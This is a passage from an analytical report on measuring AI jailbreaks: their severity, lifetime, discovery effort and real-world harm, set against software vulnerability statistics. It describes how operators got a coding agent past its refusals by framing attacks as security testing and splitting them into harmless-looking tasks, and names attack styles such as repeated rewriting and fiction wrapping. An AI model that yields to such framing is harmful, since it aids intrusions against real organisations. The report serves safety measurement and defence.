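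Even if a jailbreak doesn't degrade the model's answers, they may still be wrong. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, tested leading models on realistic requests for hacking help and found that they complied often but were only moderately accurate. Models have become much better at this work since then, so that finding is less lasting than the paper's argument that capability tests are not enough to estimate risk, which also depends on whether attackers adopt the tools and how much damage they could do with them.

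According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. They got past every platform's safeguards and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. They used two of the platforms to plan a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. After testing what they safely could and consulting experts, they judged the plans largely viable.

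The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked them to clarify where the plans' details came from. The source matters because a plan can be viable even if the AI model supplied only information available in a library. To measure the model's contribution, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators to plan the same attacks without a model. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance, and said the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information supplied.

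A randomized laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 did have such a comparison group. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience biology tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group. There was no sign that the models helped novices finish the sequence, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

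Results on the individual tasks were more favorable to AI, with the AI group doing better on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

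The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more. It also compared people who had models with people who did not, so it could not isolate the effect of safeguards. The result would understate how much a jailbroken model helps if safeguards blocked some of the participants' questions, but if they blocked nothing, it would be closer to an upper limit on how much a jailbreak of those models could have helped the same novices. A trial of jailbreaks would need one group using models with the ordinary safeguards and another using models without them.

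### Agents that carry out the attack

A jailbreak can lead to harm much more directly when the model is an agent, meaning it can run programs, browse networks or use other tools. If the agent outputs a command and runs it, nobody has to read an answer and decide to act on it.

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, disclosed that November, and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them. They got past the model's refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and dividing it into tasks that seemed harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

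Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators still had to check its claims. But an agent can often find out quickly whether a command worked and try something else, which is much harder for a novice following instructions in a laboratory.

The break-ins in this campaign were distinct, harmful events of the kind that Arbaugh and colleagues counted. However, the jailbreak only gave the intruders a capable assistant, which then had to find weaknesses in each victim's own systems. An investigator at a victim organization could date the intrusion and identify the flaw or stolen password behind it without learning that the attacker had jailbroken an AI model. The jailbreak's exploitation date is also debatable, since it could be the day the false story first worked on Claude or the day of the first successful break-in.

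Anthropic has since published figures that indicate how much its safeguards limit an agent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated multi-stage hacking operations five times each. The company repeated the test at different levels of access, because it lets approved security professionals work with fewer blocks.

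| Level of access | Trials blocked at some point | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Approved for defensive work | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Approved for simulated attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The last row roughly shows what a jailbreak could unlock if it removed every block without making the model less capable. The model would complete about two-thirds of the trials and fail the rest for reasons unrelated to safeguards. The test compared levels of access rather than ways of getting around the blocks, so the first row does not measure resistance to jailbreaks. With only ten operations, one unusually easy or hard task could noticeably change the totals.

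### Most software flaws are never seen in an attack

Most software flaws, like most jailbreaks, don't appear to lead to harm. Attackers ignore them, or at least nobody sees attackers using them. The Cyentia Institute, a security research company, and FIRST, the organization behind EPSS, estimated in 2024 that about 6% of all published CVEs had ever shown signs of exploitation. Attackers may have used some of the other 94% without anyone noticing.

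CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is smaller because its entry requirements are stricter. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear action that defenders can take, such as installing an update. A failed attempt to use a flaw on someone's system can count as exploitation, but scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing a demonstration does not. At the end of 2025, the catalogue held just under 1,500 of the more than 300,000 flaws with CVE numbers, or less than 0.5%.

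An entry in CISA's catalogue shows that attackers have used or tried to use the flaw, but not how many victims there were or how much damage they suffered. The entry's date is when CISA added the flaw, which may be long after the attacks began. Resilient Cyber also notes that the catalogue has gaps compared with VulnCheck's commercial list.

Jailbreaks and software flaws both rarely lead to harm, but they differ in who holds the evidence. A software exploit leaves traces on the victim's machine, where the victim or a hired investigator can find them and match them to a known flaw. A jailbreak leaves its traces in the AI developer's logs, while any damage happens somewhere else, perhaps months later. If the attacker downloaded a model and ran it privately, the developer may have no log.

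### Why nobody publishes a list of exploited jailbreaks

A list of exploited jailbreaks would have trouble meeting each of CISA's three requirements. Jailbreaks have no shared numbering system, evidence of their use is mostly held privately, and often only the developer can do anything about the problem. A public list could still warn governments and companies that build products on the model, but it would be less useful to an ordinary administrator than a list of missing patches.

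The reporting that would have to come first is also incomplete. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever flaw-reporting programs they have. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

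Reporting programs for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons, where they exist, usually require a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's program bars participants from discussing jailbreaks outside it without consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. Outsiders therefore cannot learn when someone reported a jailbreak or when the company stopped it, which are the dates a lifecycle study would need most. Anthropic's newer program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, because anyone can submit without signing an agreement and can publish the finding after coordinating the timing with the company.

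Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to acknowledge reports, because a written record of a known danger might help prove negligence. They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, notify every affected company, grade severity and publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take. Both writers have an interest in better access, since one reports jailbreaks himself and the other runs an organization that tests models. But their description of the contracts is easy to check, and it is consistent with Longpre and colleagues' finding that developers rarely seem to publish the reports they receive.

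These proposals would still leave out most of the harm. A researcher who reports a jailbreak knows that it works but usually doesn't know whether criminals are using it. Public test results also don't show whether anyone has misused a model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for instance, publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks each of 54 models' safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. For chemical misuse, the chance in November 2026 was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

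Developers' threat reports are the closest thing to records of actual misuse. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarizes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. It found that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to help move through a network they had already broken into.

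The analysts also rated 56% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the second half of the period, up from 33% in the first. They concluded that attackers were becoming more dangerous, but the increase could also have occurred because Anthropic became better at noticing dangerous users or more likely to gather detailed evidence about them. The 832 accounts were only the banned accounts for which it had enough detail to assess the methods.

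Unlike laboratory tests, reports like this show what real attackers ask for and at what stage of an attack they use the answers. Some also describe a whole campaign, as in the espionage case. The reports cannot show what share of jailbreaks lead to harm, because that would require knowing how many jailbreaks Anthropic missed and what happened outside its systems after each one it caught. A ban for malicious activity also does not establish that there was a jailbreak, because malware can be built from pieces of code that a model would write for an honest programmer.

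Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite more alarming reports that Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports make it hard to argue that only researchers use jailbreaks. But they are even harder to quantify, and they don't give the dates of a fix and a first attack, which are needed to calculate a time to exploit.

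### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Without records of harm, developers have to estimate how dangerous a jailbreak could be. In July 2026, Anthropic and its partners published a draft standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It covers only hacking and has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

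| Axis | What the grader asks | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | No further | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work is it to turn the known technique into an attack? | A lot of skilled prompting | Very little, since the model does most of the work |
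| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The grader scores capability gain first. If a jailbreak scores zero there, the grader stops and rates it CJS-0, even if it works on every request and anyone can find it online. A jailbreak also scores lower on capability gain if it produces many false leads and an expert has to pick out the good ones, because the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

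If a jailbreak passes this first test, its total sets a minimum level, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if one of the outputs is dangerous on its own, if the jailbreak makes other known ones worse, or if it will take a long time to fix. Severity on this scale can therefore depend partly on how long a fix is expected to take. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) includes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

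Anthropic uses Log4Shell to explain why the date of an assessment matters. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to log their activity. It became public in December 2021 and caused a worldwide rush to install fixes. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model at that time to find the flaw, when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak is serious. Anthropic then imagines someone jailbreaking a present-day model to do essentially the same thing. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

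A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall without anyone fixing it. The safeguards can be as weak as before and the technique can work just as often, but attackers have gained other ways to get the same result. The software lifecycle described by Arbaugh and colleagues partly covers this case, because a flaw can die when attackers lose interest in it. By contrast, Log4Shell's base score on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, was 10 out of 10 in December 2021 and is still 10, because that score describes what the flaw would let an attacker do to an unpatched machine. CVSS also has optional measures that can change over time, but people usually quote the base score.

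Severity on the CJS scale can also rise. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but that score rises to the maximum once someone posts the technique online. A record of a jailbreak and its severity level therefore also needs the date of the assessment and some indication of what other tools could do at the time.

The rule about capability gain is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it also suits developers. The finding in Amazon's report led to the shutdown of Fable 5, yet what the report demonstrated would probably score CJS-0 under this rule, because weaker models could do the same. Anthropic published the draft within days of Fable 5's return, so it had an interest in a scale that rated the finding as minor. This interest does not make the rule wrong, but it strengthens Hughes's case for moving the standard to an outside body.

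By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft proposal. The framework has nearly the same four axes, each scored from zero to three, and the same moving baseline. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little if criminals already sell that service, but it scores higher if the resulting attack is better than what they sell.

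The Forum asked for comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. It also stressed that people should not ignore a jailbreak that scores zero, but should handle it using ordinary policies and security ratings.

A moving baseline can also hide a risk that several companies share. Suppose two companies' cooking assistants both know a secret dessert recipe, and each has a jailbreak that reveals it. If graders assessing one jailbreak count the other company's jailbroken assistant as an existing tool, both jailbreaks score zero for capability gain. Fixing only one would leave the recipe available from the other, so neither company would have much reason to fix its own first.

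## Lifecycle quantities that can still be measured

A jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can do, and nobody has good records of the harm jailbreaks cause. Testers can more reliably measure how often a technique works on one system, how long it keeps working and how much effort it takes to find. Researchers can rebuild several lifecycle statistics from these results, but only if every test measures the same thing.

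### What a measurement has to fix

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a comparison of two attack success rates is sound if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each is an accurate measurement. They liken a mistake researchers often make with these rates to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. A larger sample would make both survival rates more precise, but they would still cover different periods.

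They define what a test measures by its criteria for success, the population of requests it represents, the conditions the attacker works under, and the rule for combining many attempts into one figure. To follow a jailbreak over time, a tester needs to hold six things fixed, or at least record how they changed:

- the technique, including how the tester makes variants of it
- the system version, meaning the model, its settings and the safeguards around it on the day of the test
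- the set of requests
- the attempt budget, and how the attacker may spend it
- the grader, with its measured error rates
- the success threshold, both for a single answer and for saying that the technique works

A published success rate may describe only the best variant of a technique. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore proposes two additional figures. The first is the gap between the best variant's success rate and the average rate across variants, divided by the best rate. The second, union coverage, is the share of requests that at least one variant unblocks. Suppose three variants of the roundabout style unblock 20, 10 and 6 of the 50 desserts. The best rate is 40% and the average is 24%, so the first figure is (40 − 24) ÷ 40, or 0.4. Union coverage is 72% if every variant unblocks different desserts, and 40% if the weaker two unblock only desserts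 that the best one also unblocks.

The attempt budget can decide which of two attacks looks stronger. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that keeps rewriting the request did 32 percentage points better than one that wraps it in layers of fiction. But the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 answers per request, and the other attack only one. When both could collect five, the rewriting attack did 50 points worse. For the second comparison, the researchers also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.

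When Chouldechova and colleagues raised a model's temperature, the average success rate for a single try barely changed until the highest settings, but the success rates for individual requests became much more varied. Two tests run at different temperatures could therefore find similar average success rates after one try but different rates after fifty.

A result for one model version may not hold for the next. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the same two families of attack succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5 and 8.19% of those on its successor, Fable 5.1. These are rates per attempt, so they are not comparable with the share of requests unblocked after several tries.

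Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates published by the inventors of the attacks they tested, partly because researchers define success differently. Some count any answer without an explicit refusal, others count a real attempt to respond, and others count only an answer that does what the request asked. A series of tests can also end early for practical reasons. The benchmark lost two of its ten chosen models when the company hosting them changed its offerings.

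*AI Security Leaderboard* fixes most of the six conditions. It names each model version and how much reasoning the model did before answering, and it dates the tests to the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. It defines a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains. It also reports a check of its automated grader against 600 human-labeled results. The grader counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

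### Which software quantities carry over

With these conditions in place, most of the software statistics have a jailbreak version, although it often measures something slightly different.

| Software quantity | Does it carry over? | Jailbreak version | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Once redefined | Time for which a technique's success rate stays above a stated threshold on a named version | Repeated tests from release onwards, under fixed conditions |
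| Time to discovery | Once redefined | Hours, tries or dollars spent before the first success | Logs of all searching, including searches that found nothing |
| Rediscovery | Once redefined | Share of techniques that two or more people find independently | Dated reports, a rule for matching them, and evidence that nobody copied |
| Time to fix | Yes for the response; once redefined for the repair | Time from report to update; time from report until the success rate falls below the threshold | Report date, the developer's update log, and tests with old prompts and new variants |
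| Window of exposure | Once redefined for hosted models; cannot be estimated for downloaded ones | Time above the threshold while users have access to the model | The data for lifetime, plus dates when the model was available |
| Remaining stock | Cannot be estimated | Only the share of working variants in a defined collection | A random sample from that collection |
| Exploitation rate | Cannot be estimated at present | Only a lower bound, from known techniques that one developer sees criminals using | A shared list of techniques, misuse records, and evidence of what happened afterwards |

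The window of exposure never ends for a downloaded model, but a hosted model's can be shorter than the jailbreak technique's lifetime, as it was when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline.

Researchers can also measure how long a technique keeps working across model versions if they use the same grader for each version. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families with a single grader. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a family. Since the release dates of methods and models are known, researchers could estimate how old a method is when it stops working well. But some smaller models had low rates because they could not follow a jailbreak's complicated instructions. The method might work again on a more capable successor, so a low rate is not always evidence of a fix.

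A technique can also have a different lifetime in each domain. The leaderboard's testers compared two versions of SpaceXAI's Grok. Ten of the jailbreaks an expert put together were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The same tests allow a rough estimate of how many jailbreaks remain. The testers assembled jailbreaks from 67 ingredients, which allow more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 at random, and 63 of these were universal on Grok 4.5. If the sample represented the whole collection, about 6% of the combinations would work, which is more than six million. None of the 1,000 worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but by the usual bound for zero successes, up to 0.3% of the combinations could still work, or 300,000 in every 100 million.

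These figures are rough, partly because the testers spread their sample evenly over 23 basic strategies instead of drawing every combination with equal probability. They are also counts of variants, not separate techniques, and blocking one ingredient might stop millions of variants at once. An attacker would not choose combinations at random either. Of 500 that an experienced tester put together by hand, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5. The collection also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers and attacks nobody has thought of yet. The number of separate techniques left to find, the closest equivalent of the software figure, is therefore unknown.

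### A technique retested every week

A technique counts as active in any week when its success rate is at or above a threshold, so its lifetime depends heavily on that threshold. Suppose a tester tests the roundabout style on the cooking assistant once a week for six weeks, using the same requests, budget and grader each time, and finds one-try success rates of 40%, 40%, 5%, 1%, 12% and 2%.

| Week | Success rate with one try | Active at 1%? | Active at 10%? | Active at 50%? | Success rate with ten tries |
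|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | Yes | No | 99% |
| 2 | 40% | Yes | Yes | No | 99% |
| 3 | 5% | Yes | No | No | 40% |
| 4 | 1% | Yes | No | No | 9.6% |
| 5 | 12% | Yes | Yes | No | 72% |
| 6 | 2% | Yes | No | No | 18% |

At a 10% threshold, the technique is active in weeks one, two and five. At 1% it is active for all six weeks, and at 50% it is never active. A company could truthfully report that it had stopped the technique after two weeks, that it had never stopped it, or that the technique had never worked.

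How long a technique counts as active depends as much on the attempt budget as on the threshold. The last column uses the formula for repeated attempts, assuming that all requests are equally hard. With ten attempts per request, the technique is active for five weeks at the 10% threshold and three weeks at the 50% threshold.

Even with an agreed threshold and budget, weekly tests can only show that a change happened between two tests, not exactly when. Suppose the tests fall on days 1, 8, 15, 22, 29 and 36, and the technique meets a threshold of 10% with one try only on days 1, 8 and 29. It stopped being active between days 8 and 15, returned between days 22 and 29, and stopped again between days 29 and 36. If nothing else happened between tests, the total active time over these 35 days was from about 7 to 28 days. Its true lifetime could be longer, because the technique was already working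 at the first test and might have returned after the last one. The tests would also miss a brief failure of the safeguards that began and ended between two of them.

The developer can narrow these ranges because it knows when it released each update. If it released only one between days 8 and 15, the rate very probably fell then. An outside tester could retest daily instead, but this takes more attempts. A tester limited to 100 attempts a week could make only about 14 a day, too few to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 12% one.

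Even with 100 attempts per test, a measured rate of 12% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 20%, and a measured rate of 5% would have one of roughly 2% to 11%. Both intervals include the 10% threshold. The increase from 1% in week four to 12% in week five would be hard to explain by chance, so the true rate probably rose, but it may not have crossed 10%. At the 1% threshold, week four counts as active because of a single success.

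Retesting a technique can also make it stop working sooner, which distorts the measurement. The developer may notice the repeated prompts and ban the tester's account or add the prompts to its training data. Testers who publish all their success rates, with the number of attempts behind each, at least let readers apply a different threshold.

### Counting tries until the first success

Time to discovery is easier to measure in effort than in days, because testers can record when a search began and how much work it took, while nobody knows when attackers started looking for a particular jailbreak.

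*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) treats the first successful jailbreak as the event in a survival analysis, the kind of medical statistics that Ablon applied to secret software flaws. An automated attacker tries to get an AI agent to carry out a harmful task. It writes a plan that splits the task into steps and pursues the plan for up to ten turns of conversation. If the plan fails, it writes a new one, stopping after ten plans. The study used 176 prompts covering 44 tasks and recorded which plan, if any, was the first to succeed, with the number of plans tried taking the place of time.

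The discovery curve is the probability that at least one of the first *s* plans succeeds, for each *s* from one to ten. The hazard at *s* is the probability that plan *s* succeeds, given that all earlier plans failed. Suppose the first plan succeeds on 20 of 100 tasks and the second on 8 of the remaining 80. The hazard falls from 20% to 10%, perhaps because the first plan already succeeded on the easy tasks. Tasks on which all ten plans fail stay in the calculation as unfinished cases.

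Talokar and colleagues summarize the curve by adding up its values. Suppose an attacker has unblocked 50%, 60% and 60% of tasks on one model after one, two and three plans, and 0%, 30% and 60% on another. Both models end at a success rate of 60%, but the totals are 1.7 and 0.9 because the attacker succeeded much sooner on the first model.

They also use a standard hazard model to compare the same task under different conditions. For example, they find that attacks in less widely used languages were not consistently more likely to succeed, although earlier chatbot studies had suggested they would be.

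The approach works for any system that a tester can attack repeatedly, and it uses the failures as well as the successes. However, one plan may take two messages and another ten, so the same number of plans can require different amounts of effort. The curve also describes only one automated attacker, and a better attacker would produce a steeper curve on the same model.

### From hours of evasion to an estimate of risk

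Clymer and colleagues measure effort in hours. They plot evasion cost curves, which show the number of requests a tester has fulfilled against the time spent, and then estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent.

The shape of the curve matters as well as its end point. Suppose one tester fulfills no requests for 20 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and fulfills 30 in the next two hours. Another finds no general method and needs two hours for each of the 30 requests, or 60 hours in total. The first curve is flat and then steep, while the second rises slowly throughout. If the first tester's jailbreak became public, the next person could skip the 20 hours of searching.

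How the developer scores the answers also affects the curve. The developer could penalize testers for submitting wrong information, since a real attacker who relied on it would be set back. In their main example, Clymer and colleagues instead let testers resubmit without penalty, at most once every five minutes. Revealing the correct answers in advance would make the test even easier for the red team. Testers may also take the requests in any order, whereas an attacker would need to follow the steps of a project. These choices are cautious because they make the safeguards look weaker than they are. But if developers choose differently, an hour in one developer's test may not equal an hour in another's.

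After adding time for account bans, the developer combines the curves into an estimate of *E*(*r*), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. The uplift model then uses this to compare the expected harm with and without the assistant:

*R*(none) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(none, *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*(safeguarded) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(safeguarded, *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

uplift = *R*(safeguarded) − *R*(none)

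Here *a* is the number of attempts to cause the harm each year, and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and *p* is the probability of success after *t* hours. The integral averages that probability over attackers with different amounts of patience. (The published formula for *R*(none) uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant, which seems to be a misprint.)

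The safeguards enter through one more equation:

*p*(safeguarded, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected, *r*/*Q*)

*Q* is the number of requests per hour that someone would make without safeguards. An attacker who has had *r* requests fulfilled has made the same progress with or without safeguards, but the safeguards add *E*(*r*) hours to the time it took.

Suppose 100 people a year try to work out a secret dessert. Half give up after 30 hours and half after 60. They make one request an hour with an unprotected assistant, but evading a protected assistant's safeguards adds two hours to each request. Someone who works for 60 hours with the protected assistant therefore makes 20 requests and has the same chance of succeeding as someone who spends 20 hours with the unprotected one, which experts put at 10%. Someone who works for 30 hours with the protected assistant makes ten requests and has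 a 2% chance.

| | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after 30 hours | 1% | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of success after 60 hours | 6% | 40% | 10% |
| Expected successes per year | 3.5 | 30 | 6 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 2.5 successes a year, compared with 26.5 for the unprotected one. If somebody published a jailbreak that cut the evasion time to zero, the safeguarded assistant's added risk would rise to 26.5 successes a year, even though the model had not changed.

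The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues concede that some are false, but they think a developer can make them all conservative. One is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly. A sensible attacker would stop using the assistant if the safeguards wasted more time than it saved. In the equation, that attacker keeps using it, so the model's output could even imply that the world is safer with the assistant than without it. Another assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, which would be false if news of an easy jailbreak attracted new attackers.

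The model also gives a version of the window of exposure that does not depend on a success threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example values, the estimated risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects. A developer that can respond within one month would be fast enough in that case, but far too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. The acceptable length of a window therefore depends on the harm, and Clymer and colleagues warn that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause the harm.

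### Why patching looks different in a test

The developer in this example updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. An ordinary red-team test would not measure the benefit of these updates properly. Clymer and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak may need only a few answers that day, because most of the project is other work. By the next day, the update may have blocked the jailbreak. A tester has no other work and could submit every request on the list before the update arrives.

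If the list has 60 requests and an attacker can use only three answers a day, one jailbreak gives the tester 60 answers and the attacker three, so the test would make the safeguards look much weaker than they are in practice. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer update the safeguards after 24 hours or after a tester has fulfilled three requests, whichever comes first. They set the limit at three because that is their figure for the most answers an attacker could use in a day.

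This correction would be too generous if attackers saved up answers for later. Someone who expected the jailbreak to stop working could ask all 60 questions in one evening. That would not help with questions that depend on the result of an earlier step, but it might cover much of the list.

A test may also produce too few jailbreaks to show how well patching works. Clymer and colleagues suggest that when a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer should make several edited versions of it and give each to a different tester. The results show how much further testers get from the same starting point when the safeguards keep changing, and depend less on one tester's luck.

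Daily patching helps only with jailbreaks the developer knows about. Peng and colleagues likewise say that a fast response depends on finding new jailbreaks before criminals exploit them. A developer may get some warning if people first try a jailbreak on something mild, such as making the model repeat a swear word, but not if an attacker goes straight to a dangerous request and tells nobody.

### From red-team hours to finds per week

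Software statistics are in days or years, so comparing them with hours of red-teaming requires a conversion. Suppose a red team works for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the hazard is a constant λ per hour, the chance of finding nothing is e^(−1,000λ). This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 0.003, so the team can be 95% confident that the hazard is no higher than that.

If attackers spend 2,000 hours a week searching, they could make up to six finds a week (2,000 × 0.003). At that rate, the first find would take 28 hours on average. The true rate could also be zero, because the test cannot distinguish a system that people will break tomorrow from one that nobody will ever break. To lower the upper limit to one find a year, the red team would need about 312,000 hours without a success, or roughly 150 people working full time for a year. Cunningham and colleagues reported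 1,700 hours without a full success, which would still allow up to about 3.5 finds a week at the same level of attacker effort.

The calculation assumes a constant hazard, meaning that every hour of searching is equally likely to succeed, so a developer can add up different testers' hours. But someone might need to spend 50 hours learning about the safeguards before having any chance of success. A hundred testers working ten hours each would then find nothing, while one persistent attacker might succeed in the second week. The hazard could also fall if people try the easy ideas first and run out of them. Reporting how long each person worked, as evasion cost curves do, would reveal some of these differences that a total leaves out.

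It also assumes that an hour of an attacker's time is as productive as an hour of a tester's. The limit of six finds a week falls to 0.6 if attackers are a tenth as productive, and rises to 60 if automated tools make them ten times as productive. Attackers find less per hour when they repeat one another's failed ideas, and may find more when they share their progress.

The count of red-team hours may be wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested the system that Cunningham and colleagues later improved, estimated hours from testers' activity. The researchers divided the query log into short periods, counted the periods in which a tester was active, and chose the period length that best matched the hours testers had reported in a survey. They warn that testers may have overstated their hours. If a reported 1,000 hours were really 800, the limit in the example would rise from six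 finds a week to 7.5.

Measuring effort in dollars avoids relying on people to remember how many hours they worked. For models on which its testers found no universal jailbreak, *AI Security Leaderboard* gives a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one. In the simplest version, if testers spend $9,000 without finding a jailbreak, the average cost of finding one is probably at least $3,000. The bound applies only to the testers' search method, in which they chose combinations in advance and did not adapt them to a model's answers. An attacker who did adapt might pay less or more.

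Once a jailbreak is published, effort and time are no longer linked, and the rate of further finds hardly matters until the developer blocks the published one. When the developer updates the safeguards, the hours spent testing the old version no longer bound the hazard for the new one. Applying the thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would require showing that the newer version is at least as hard to break.

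The number of attacker-hours is probably the least certain figure. A developer can estimate the hours spent on accounts its monitoring has flagged, but it will miss attackers who avoid detection or practice on downloaded models first. If the real figure were 20,000 hours a week instead of 2,000, the same red-team result would allow 60 finds a week.
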